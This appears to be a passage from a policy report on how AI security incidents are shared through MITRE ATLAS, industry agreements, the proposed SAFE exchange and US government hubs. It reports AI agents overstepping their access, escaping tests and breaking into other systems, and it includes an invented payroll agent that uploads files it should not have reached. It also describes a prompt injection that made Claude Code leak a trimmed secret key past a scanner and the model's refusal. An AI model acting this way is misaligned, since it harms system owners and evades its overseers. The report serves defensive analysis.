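Technique numbers link cases from organisations that would never share an ISAC. In California, a man got at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments between 2020 and 2021 by wearing wigs to match photographs on forged driving licences. His case study lists two of the techniques from the tax fraud, AML.T0047 and AML.T0015, although he had no virtual camera. iProov's staff staged an attack closer to the tax fraud, using face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass the kind of remote identity check that banks carry out on new customers (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using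 face-swap tools*). A bank's fraud team could learn from all three cases.

But iProov's result also counts against the catalogue. A very similar trick still worked, at least in a test environment, two years after MITRE's leaflet and about seven years after the fraud began. Publishing a technique doesn't make anyone defend against it, and ATLAS has no members whom MITRE could ask about their defences.

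ATLAS also has no fields for the victim's industry, the money lost or the remedy, so these details go into the free-text description. A bank therefore can't search the catalogue for the ten attacks that cost financial firms the most. An ISAC could add these details for its members, which is one reason the two channels work better together.

### The AI Incident Sharing initiative

A public case study needs a victim who accepts publicity or an incident that is already known, so MITRE set up a more private way to share incidents. On 2 October 2024, its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a company-funded research group, launched the AI Incident Sharing initiative with more than 15 organisations. MITRE (2024) names Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC among the partners.

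Anyone can report an incident through a public website. Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's work on trustworthy AI, told IT Brew (2024) that the form has few required fields so that more people will use it. Colter and colleagues list the details most useful to others: which models or data the incident affected, which system and users, who the attacker was and how the victim detected it. MITRE also accepts reports of accidents, which are outside the public catalogue's scope.

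Liaghati said that MITRE sanitises and anonymises the reports, so that companies needn't worry about their reputations. MITRE didn't explain in its announcement how it does this. Removing the name is probably enough to protect a hospital whose chatbot leaked patient records, since there are thousands of hospitals. The developer of a large model is harder to protect. Few companies make such models, and a useful account of the weakness would have to describe how the model behaved, which could easily identify the developer.

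The reports go to what MITRE calls a community of trusted contributors. MITRE considers organisations for membership when they submit an incident, and its announcement mentions no other way for outsiders to join. MS-ISAC, by contrast, now charges its members a fee. Requiring a report discourages companies from taking information without giving any, but it seems to leave out organisations that have had no incident yet, which may have the most to gain from a warning.

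MITRE built the incident record on STIX 2.1, the format that threat-sharing bodies already use, so companies do not have to buy or write new software to read the reports. ATLAS is also available in STIX, so a report can point to the technique an attacker used. The report can include any ordinary indicators as well. SecurityWeek described the initiative as modelled on traditional intelligence sharing.

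MITRE compares the initiative to two others that it runs. One is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which it runs for CISA and which gives each known software vulnerability a number in a public list. The other is a database of aviation safety information that helps identify hazards. The aviation database is the closer comparison, because both it and the initiative are meant to spot dangers across many organisations and both cover accidents.

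MITRE did not give the number of submissions in its launch announcement or in its later accounts from May 2025 and May 2026, so it is hard to tell how well the initiative works. Reports from five companies a year would tell members very little that they couldn't read in the news, while reports from five hundred might make the initiative the best source on AI incidents.

### What the Secure AI programme added

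The initiative came out of Secure AI, a project the Center began in June 2024. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), the Center's research director set out four aims for the following year: to expand ATLAS, speed up the sharing of incidents, produce vulnerability reports that others could reproduce, and give companies ways to rehearse attacks on their own AI systems.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported the results a year later. The project had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, many of them about AI agents and large language models. MITRE moved to monthly releases and made it easier to propose entries. The team also wrote scenarios for rehearsing attacks, in which a tester hides malicious instructions in text that a company's chatbot will read.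 The accompanying code lets the company choose which model to attack.

The team also helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of a new incident. Such reports partly solve the problem of late entries, because they can describe an attack while people are still dealing with it, and the techniques can go into the catalogue later.

Cunningham and Dotter don't mention the incident-sharing initiative by name, or the reproducible vulnerability reports. Both may have continued quietly, but the only public evidence of progress is for the catalogue. That is understandable, because MITRE can write a case study from published research without anyone's permission, but it can share a private incident only if a company decides to submit it.

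The Center has made Secure AI a lasting programme, which now continues as Secure AI 2026. MITRE ATLAS has public code for an AI agent that answers questions about the catalogue.

### An agent that used access it should not have had

The tax fraud fits the format well because it had attackers, a victim and a sequence of deliberate steps. Failures of AI agents are a harder test, although some fit just as well. The newest case study in the July release, AML.CS0067, concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers at Microsoft hid instructions in the kind of text outsiders can post there, such as a comment on a piece of code. The text looked like a compliance review and told the agent to read a secret key from the computer's memory, cut off the first few characters and write out the rest.

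The agent did so. Its command-line tool ran in a sandbox, but its file-reading tool did not. Removing the key's first characters got it past GitHub's automatic scan for leaked secrets and past the model's refusal to reveal them. Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. ATLAS published its entry on 31 July, twelve weeks after the fix.

Now suppose there is no attacker. A company asks an agent to clean up old files and gives it an account that mistakenly has access to the payroll folder. The agent finds that an outside conversion service would finish the job faster and uploads the payroll folder to it. The columns below compare this invented incident with the Microsoft exercise.

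| | Claude Code exercise | Payroll agent (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Exercise | Incident |
| Actor | Microsoft's security researchers | The agent, the employee who set the task, or whoever set up the account |
| Target | Claude Code on GitHub | Nobody chose one; the payroll files were what leaked |
| What happened | Hidden instructions led the agent to reveal a key | The agent opened files that it should not have been able to open and sent them out |
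| Remedy | A new version of the software | Narrower permissions at this one company |

The actor field takes free text, so an analyst could write "AI agent". The tactics are harder to apply, because all sixteen definitions in ATLAS begin with "The adversary is" and the payroll incident had no adversary. ATLAS defines exfiltration, the tactic for getting data out, as an adversary trying to steal it, whereas the agent was trying to tidy up.

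An analyst could treat the agent as the adversary anyway. This would help people who monitor networks, because payroll data on its way to an unknown service looks much the same whoever sends it. But readers would learn how the data left and might not learn the cause, which was that the account had too many permissions and which the company had to correct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 lie somewhere in between, since they used attackers' methods though nobody had ordered an attack.

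The incident-sharing initiative would accept the payroll report, because it covers accidents, and Sundar promised in 2025 to pass on anonymised information about "attacks and failures". But while ATLAS turns attacks into numbered techniques that anyone can look up, there seems to be no equivalent for a failure without an attacker.

### Failures without a patch, a signature or a number

A more general objection is that a format built for software flaws will either reject AI failures or record them in a form that nobody can use. Much of ordinary threat sharing works because a warning contains something the recipient can act on at once, such as a patch to install, a signature (a pattern that security software can search for) or a CVE number that tells everyone they are discussing the same flaw. If a model sends out a file because a sentence misled it, there may be none of these. The next attacker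 will phrase the sentence differently, and the developer often has no lasting fix to release.

The objection is partly right, but some AI failures do fit. The Claude Code weakness had a patch, because the fault lay in the software around the model. Even an attack on a model can get a CVE number, as one on the email filter of the security company Proofpoint did (CVE-2019-20634). Researchers noticed that the filter left its scores in message headers. They used the scores to train a copy of the model, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter let through.

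Problems in ordinary software can also go unrecorded. Colter and colleagues describe ShadowRay, an attack on Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many computers. Ray let people submit jobs without checking that they had permission. Security scans left this out while people disputed whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Attackers used it for seven months to steal data and computing power, and one estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines at almost $1 billion. ATLAS could describe what the attackers did without settling the dispute, which is an advantage of recording techniques instead of flaws.

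MITRE's most direct answer is the third of Sundar's aims, vulnerability reports that other people can verify and reproduce. The Center planned to work on this with the AI groups of CVE and of its sister list, CWE, which classifies types of weakness. Reproducibility matters more for AI than for most software, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A good report would have to include the model version, the settings and how often the attack succeeded. A developer could then at least measure whether a change had lowered the success rate. But none of the results Cunningham and Dotter listed a year later were of this kind.

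ATLAS also lists mitigations. Those added in 2024 include filters on a model's output and logs of how people and programs use the model. Attackers can evade a filter, so it doesn't fix a flaw as a patch would. Logs don't prevent attacks by themselves, but they would have helped the company with the payroll agent see which files had left and where they went, and write a report that others could learn from.

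The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system that sends a researcher's single report to the relevant developers, coordinators and databases. This would help someone who finds a weakness shared by several companies' models and would otherwise have to fill in a separate form for each company. The system still depends on a description that all the recipients can use.

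They haven't agreed on one. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and the slides for one talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), list "Common Data Fields" and "Naming Things" among the topics. McGregor and his colleagues also suggest monitoring AI incidents as public health agencies monitor disease. That approach suits failures without a signature fairly well, since an agency can count cases and notice a rise before anyone understands the cause. However, it needs many reports, which a catalogue of selected, instructive examples can't supply.

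A better format would not bring in the companies with the most evidence either. Microsoft has supported ATLAS from the start, and the partners that MITRE credited in 2024 and 2026 include banks, security vendors and a hospital company. Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. These developers can contribute in other ways, and the catalogue includes some weaknesses in their products, but its information about the leading models comes mostly from people outside the companies that make them. Microsoft researchers found the Claude Code flaw, for example, and Radware researchers found the one in ChatGPT.

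## The case for AI companies sharing with one another

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are missing from MITRE's lists of partners, but all four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers support. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement on exchanging information about threats to their models. Supporters of this approach think warnings should pass between developers first, because developers see the most and can act soonest.

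Suppose an AI developer bans an attacker for using its model to write malicious code. The attacker can open an account with a second developer the same afternoon. The first developer knows the attacker's methods and perhaps payment details, but the second knows nothing about the attacker. Warning the second developer could stop the attacker from using its model against any hospital, whereas warning one hospital only tells that hospital what to look for.

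Developers also tend to have the same problems at the same time. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. If one developer works out why its agents leave their test environment, its rivals could use the explanation the same day.

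Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a meeting of leaders in October 2026 that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from developers, but that the governments and businesses using those models also run into serious failures and near misses. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he proposed an international trial of incident reporting. His point is a good reason to include users in some form of sharing, but it isn't an argument against developers sharing among themselves.

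### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure channels for information about AI risks. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what rivals could tell one another. Meanwhile, the Forum practised on public material, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and when OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models.

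The agreement covers weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate those models. It also covers "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, hack computers or act autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still lists these categories, which are deliberately narrow. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a problem and spares them messages they can't use.

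Some AI threats don't fit the published categories well. A criminal who uses an ordinary paid account to write deceptive emails may not need to break into the model or manipulate it. If an AI agent breaks into another company, the member whose model it runs on could tell the others about the capability of concern this revealed. But the categories don't cover the incident itself, including its victim, cause and remedy.

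The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to test its own model, strengthen its filters or generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its product more attractive to customers. This limit makes sharing less risky, though it is harder to keep for some kinds of information. Engineers who learn that a rival's new model has become much better at hacking, for example, can't forget it when planning their own.

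The full agreement isn't public, so it is hard to judge how well the limits work. An online comment from 2025, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, makes the same complaint and asks how, if at all, anyone will enforce the agreement, but it still welcomes the Forum. A company's lawyers and press officers might let it share safety research with other developers that they would not let it publish.

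Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026. The Forum has also used it to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that either a researcher or an attacker might send, such as a question about a virus. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gave no example of a warning that stopped an attack and no figures on how many warnings members had sent or how quickly. It is also unclear how evenly the six companies contribute.

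The clearest reported use of sharing between AI companies is to detect the copying of models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This is often legitimate, but US developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of their terms of service. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post on the risks of AI vendors, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to share detection methods through the Forum. The account is second-hand but unsurprising, since all three lose if a competitor copies their models, and sharing a detection method does little to help a rival build a better one.

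The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that such copying also endangers infrastructure, because the student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. He also asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting from scratch. The channels he listed were the Forum's agreement, the ISACs and the developers' own arrangements with government. IT-ISAC objected to a separate AI centre for much the same reason, and both organisations were defending a channel they run.

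Meserole also said that the hacking abilities of the newest models matched forecasts from more than a year earlier, and that they surprised policymakers because too few of them were following the trend. That is a good argument for developers to share information with everyone else. He was especially worried about small organisations in water, health care and local government, which skilled attackers used to ignore but may not once AI makes attacks cheap. None of these organisations belongs to the Forum. The Forum's next step is a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

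### SAFE, an exchange for agents that misbehave

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of what companies' own AI agents do wrong. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft of the proposal on 4 August. The Alliance has more than 120 organisations, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) reports that contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and the software company Red Hat wrote the draft with other members.

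According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. A company would have to report regardless of its intentions, though it could explain that its staff thought the environment was a simulation.

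The draft sets these deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member does |
| --- | --- |
| As soon as possible | Warns the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on the remedy |

The payroll agent's mistake is hard to record in ATLAS, but its owner would report it to SAFE. Members would also keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and its permissions, so an analyst could see that the account had access to a folder it should never have reached. SAFE would then look for the same mistake in other reports and recommend a control. It could also publish tests and detection rules.

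Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder and said that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In aviation, the two are separate. NASA's system collects voluntary accounts from pilots and others in the field, while accident investigators read the flight recorders. SAFE would ask companies for both an account and a recording, and the recording would reveal much more about a company's product.

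Reports of near misses may be the most useful to share. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies running similar agents need to hear about agents that probe a boundary and fail to get past it.

SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a request for comments in early September 2026, and the exchange does not seem to have begun taking reports since. The Alliance has produced other things. Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing AI models, on 1 December with help from Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A shared test suite is much easier to agree on than an exchange of reports, since no contributor has to admit that anything went wrong.

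The draft promises independent governance, so that no single vendor controls the findings. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software projects, took over the Alliance in September, which helps keep it independent. But Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so two of the five companies named as drafters will soon have the same owner.

A bigger problem is that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members of the Alliance, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October, although OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents prompted the proposal by breaking out of tests, would have no duties under it. Microsoft belongs to both the Alliance and the Forum. Asked why OpenAI was absent, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said that hundreds of companies were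 waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he did not say that OpenAI was one of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body of their own, modelled on the one that oversees US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hope to launch it by early 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which is easily confused with SAFE. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, says SAFA would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. The founders don't expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. If both plans succeed, a break-in by an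 AI agent could fall under either set of rules or neither, depending on whose agent it was.

### Paying for membership with information

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit association of security companies, requires every member to share its findings with the others. Security companies compete for the same customers, so they have as much reason as AI developers to keep their findings to themselves.

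In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026), Jeremy Brown of Trinity Cyber, which inspects internet traffic for threats, says that his company contributes several thousand indicators a week and receives other members' indicators in return. Members also send one another research before they publish it, so analysts have time to check the findings against their own data. Brown was writing on the Alliance's website, so he was unlikely to dwell on its faults, but the Frontier Model Forum has published nothing as specific about what any of its members contributes.

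The rule works well for indicators because they are easy to count, but AI developers would struggle to copy it. Ten thousand jailbreaks may be one trick in ten thousand wordings, and a single honest account of a near miss may be more useful than all of them. If the Forum set a weekly quota, members would probably fill it with whatever was easiest to send. It could instead ask members to rate how useful each other's contributions are, but with six members, everyone would soon know who had given whom a low rating.

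Developers also publish threat reports. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, spoke at the same hearing as Meserole. She said that Google describes attackers' misuse of AI in a quarterly tracker, and that it had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Google's competitors can read its reports, and so can a water company that belongs to no information-sharing group.

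These reports do the publisher less harm than one might expect, and may even help it, because a company that describes an attacker it caught looks competent. The publisher chooses which cases to report and when, and it has much less reason to report an attack that it missed for six months or an AI agent that nearly escaped containment. Attackers also read the reports, so the publisher has to leave out details that a private message could include.

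| Arrangement | Who contributes | Who receives | Must recipients contribute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum agreement | Six AI developers | The same six | No, sharing is voluntary |
| SAFE (draft) | Members that have an incident | Affected organisations first, then members and the public | Only if they have something to report |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | Security companies | The same companies | Yes |
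| Public threat reports | The developer that writes them | Anyone, including attackers | No |

### What holds rivals back

The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or "competitive disadvantage". AI developers have this last fear partly because sharing can reveal trade secrets. To explain how someone poisoned its training data, a developer may have to reveal where it gets the data. If it warns that an unreleased model can write working attacks, it also tells competitors how good the model is and perhaps when to expect it.

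Reputation matters because the companies sell to the same customers. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers would like to know that one of them had an agent escape last month, and the other supplier's sales staff would have a reason to tell it. Removing the company's name from a report would not help much in a group of six, because the other members could probably guess which company it was.

Customers may also object to sharing, because the evidence of an attack often includes text typed into the model, and some of that text may belong to a law firm or a hospital. Even if the contract allows the developer to use the text for security, the customer may not expect it to end up with Google or Microsoft. The developer can remove names and documents first, but that takes work, and a summary without the original text may be too vague to test against another model.

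Companies outside the big six have the same worries. Weatherford admitted that someone at a member company would always ask whether such sharing was best for the company. He said the Alliance's success depended on its participants and pointed to how many there were. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" to SAFE, but the companies most likely to push back had not joined.

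### Free riding

A company may also take the others' warnings and send none of its own. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), a paper about the ISACs' early years. In their model, a firm acting alone spends on security until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of losses. If firms share what they know, each can reach the same level of security for less money, and so spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending.

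The gains depend on firms keeping their promises to share. Each firm would do better by receiving information and sending none, but if they all reason that way, the sharing stops and they spend too little on security. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that sharing needs a further incentive to last. The Cyber Threat Alliance's rule is one such incentive.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modelled firms that compete on price and choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share. In their model, sharing and investment rise together, and sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes and when the firms are larger. The few very large companies selling similar AI models seem to meet both conditions.

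The two papers differ on whether shared information replaces a firm's own effort, and for AI the answer probably depends on the information. A company that receives a list of an attacker's addresses can block them without having to find them itself, but it has to test a new jailbreak on its own model and then retrain the model or change its filters. A developer with no safety team would therefore get little out of a jailbreak report. Neither paper covers AI, where a security warning can reveal how good the sender's next product is. That drawback could outweigh the advantage that Gal-Or and Ghose found for close competitors.

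### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two AI companies face one new attack in each round, and each is equally likely to spot it first. The one that spots it can warn the other. A warning prevents a loss of 10 for the receiver and causes a loss of 3 for the sender, in staff time and in what it gives away.

If the two companies faced only one attack, the one that spotted it would keep quiet and save 3. If they expect many more, it also has to consider what it would lose later by staying silent. Suppose each company keeps sharing as long as the other does, and stops for good the first time the other withholds a warning. In each future round of sharing, a company is equally likely to save 10 or pay 3, so it gains 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. By staying silent now, it saves 3 but loses that average gain of 3.5 in every later round.

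A company values a gain in each round at a fraction *d* of the same gain one round earlier, so if *d* = 0.8, a gain of 10 next round is worth 8 now. All the future rounds together are then worth 3.5 × *d* / (1 − *d*). The company shares if that is at least 3, so *d* must be at least 3 / 6.5, or about 0.46.

| Cost of sending | Average gain per future round | Smallest *d* at which sharing lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
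| 3 | 3.5 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Both companies would still be better off sharing at a cost of 9, because each warning saves 10. But the gain is so small that only a very patient company would give up 9 today for it.

The more often attacks come, the less patient the companies have to be. Suppose a company values a gain a year away 10% less than one today. If it expects one attack a year worth a warning, its *d* is 0.9, and it will give up 6 to send a warning but not 9. If it expects one a month, its *d* is about 0.99, and it will give up either. So a channel that carries small, frequent warnings has a better chance of carrying one that the sender must give up a lot to send. A company's *d* also falls if it doubts that the arrangement will last, for example because it expects to be so far ahead in two years that its rivals will have nothing to tell it.

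This assumes that a company always finds out when the other withholds a warning. Suppose it finds out only one time in ten. At a cost of 3, the smallest *d* then rises from 0.46 to about 0.90, and at a cost of 9 it rises to more than 0.99. A developer's own near misses fit this case, because admitting one is embarrassing and nobody else knows it happened. The Forum's limits on use may lower the cost of sending a warning, but they don't make a withheld warning easier to notice.

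The companies also have to spot fairly similar numbers of attacks. If one of them spots three attacks in four, it shares warnings much more often than it receives them, and it needs a *d* of about 0.92 to keep sharing at a cost of 3. If it spots four in five, it loses by sharing however patient it is. This could make it hard for the Forum to bring in smaller AI companies, even if they need the warnings more.

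### The hospital

Suppose the second company is instead a hospital that uses AI but never spots an attack first. Each warning still saves the hospital 10 and the developer still loses 3 by sending it, so together they are 7 better off. But the developer gets nothing back in any round. No value of *d* helps, because the developer has no future gain to expect. The hospital can't threaten to stop sending warnings, since it never sent any.

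Adding hospitals increases the loss to society without changing the developer's decision. If a thousand hospitals could use the same warning, they lose 10,000 in total when the developer stays silent, and the developer still saves at least 3. It may save more, because a message to a thousand organisations is more likely to leak. A rule like the Cyber Threat Alliance's would keep the hospitals out altogether.

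The hospital could pay, and any price between 3 and 10 would leave both sides better off. Hospitals already do something like this when they buy protection from a security company, which may belong to the Cyber Threat Alliance and build other members' indicators into its product. A single warning is harder to sell, because the hospital can't tell what it is worth before hearing it. If the hospital is the developer's customer, the developer may warn it for free to keep its business. That doesn't help a hospital whose attacker uses a model the hospital has never bought.

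In practice, hospitals also have information to share. A hospital would be the first to know that its AI note-taker had put one patient's diagnosis in another patient's file. If hospitals sent enough reports like that, a developer would have something to lose by ignoring them. One hospital would rarely have enough to offer, but a few hundred reporting together through Health-ISAC might.

The hospital would fare better under SAFE's draft than under any bargain between rivals. The draft invites operators of critical infrastructure to take part, and a member whose agent got into the hospital's systems would have to warn the hospital, regardless of what the hospital had contributed. But the hospital could rely on a warning only if the agent's developer had joined.

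## The case for a central government hub

A government hub could warn a hospital regardless of what the hospital had contributed, just as public forecasters warn people about floods. Its supporters' best argument is that it could gather the information for these warnings. The evidence of an AI attack is often split between developers, operators and intelligence agencies, and only a government can legally see all of it.

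Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group wants to use a commercial AI model against water companies. The model's developer notices a few accounts asking detailed questions about one make of pump controller, but engineers ask such questions too. A water company that uses the controller records some failed logins, as it does most weeks. None of the three has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Someone who saw all three pieces of information would know which accounts to ban and which machines to disconnect.

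A government is essential for sharing classified intelligence but only helpful for sharing other information. The developer and the water company could exchange what they know without one, through an ISAC or directly. They couldn't get the agency's report, because it is classified and most of their staff have no security clearance.

AI companies and the government each lack knowledge the other has. A commentary in TIME argues that AI companies don't have the classified intelligence they would need to understand who might misuse their models for weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up".

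How much a central hub could help depends on its design, because a hub wouldn't make secret information any less secret. The US government has proposed one hub, the AI-ISAC, and built another, Gold Eagle. A former defence official has proposed a third for the most sensitive material.

### The AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to create the AI-ISAC with help from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre was meant to help infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence" with one another.

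In that phrase, "AI-security" could refer to attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, or both. "Intelligence" suggests that the government would contribute information as well as receive it, but it's unclear whether any of it would be classified. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange warnings through the centre and brief the government, which could then alert operators to new malware or weaknesses in AI models. The water company in the example could learn of the developer's suspicions this way without belonging to a developers' group.

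It would also be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, which IT-ISAC's leaders see as a reason not to build it.

At an industry event on 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that a draft memo on setting up the centre was still going through the agencies, that it offered "a couple of different options", and that he knew of no completion date. Nextgov quoted him as saying that the most important thing was the right balance between government and industry leadership. He wanted to settle this early so that companies wouldn't later feel they had to create a parallel group.

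The balance between government and company control affects what companies will say. If officials ran the centre, a developer might worry that reports of its own failures would reach a regulator. If companies ran it, the centre might not differ much from the private groups that Andersen didn't want to copy, and intelligence agencies might be slower to trust it.

In July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, the newest item the news site CyberScoop listed on the AI-ISAC was still Andersen's February talk. By then the administration had launched Gold Eagle, six weeks after ordering it. Gold Eagle was probably easier to start because it could use an existing system for reporting software flaws, whereas the AI-ISAC needs an agreement on who will be in charge.

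A private organisation called AI-ISAC launched in Florida in October 2025, three months after the Action Plan. It did not need the government's permission to form, and it is not the federal centre that the Plan describes. A company that receives an invitation from "the AI-ISAC" should check which organisation sent it.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, especially those found by AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to set it up, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Companies would take part voluntarily.

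The order followed the arrival of AI models that can find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos. If fifty organisations run such models on the same popular program, they may all find the same flaw and report it to the same few programmers. The clearinghouse is meant to reduce repeated scanning, confirm which flaws are real and get the important fixes out first.

The hub was not ready when the 30 days ran out. A week later, a CyberScoop commentary warned that urgency might produce something that "functions like a committee", holding meetings and stalling when the work got hard. The White House (2026) announced the hub's launch in mid-July.

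SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't yet said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed Gold Eagle inside the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. In August CISA said it was helping to run the initiative. Vulnerability reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates. The institute also houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts have handled software flaws for decades.

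The Treasury is an odd choice to lead a software programme, but large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* took the Treasury's statements as a sign that financial institutions would come first.

### One flaw, step by step

Suppose two banks and an AI company each run an AI model on the same free program for unpacking compressed files, and all three models find the same flaw within a week. The steps in this hypothetical case follow officials' descriptions.

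The three send in their reports. In a talk, Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, described an AI-powered front end that sorts the submissions and picks out those that need a closer look (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). Gold Eagle then validates the reports by checking that the flaws exist. AI models can write convincing reports of nonexistent flaws, and the volunteers who maintain free software can lose hours to each false report.

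Duplicates are then removed, which reduces the three reports to one. If that report meets CISA's requirements, a case is opened in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

The older process for disclosing flaws then takes over. CISA's analysts have used it for years, and Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides from before Gold Eagle, describes it. An analyst checks that the flaw has no CVE number or earlier case, then puts the finder in touch with the program's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, and a laboratory can assess how much damage it could do. Because the makers here are volunteers, they may also need help with the repair. A White House official said engineers from industry and government would work together to rank and fix flaws.

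Finally, the fix has to reach everyone who uses the program, including those who don't know they use it because it is built into another product. Sector centres can help. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, has joined Gold Eagle and plans to pass relevant findings to its members, who can also apply to take part themselves, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). So the hub and the ISACs need not compete, and a small water company would hear about the flaw from the same people who send it other warnings.

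### What Gold Eagle has handled

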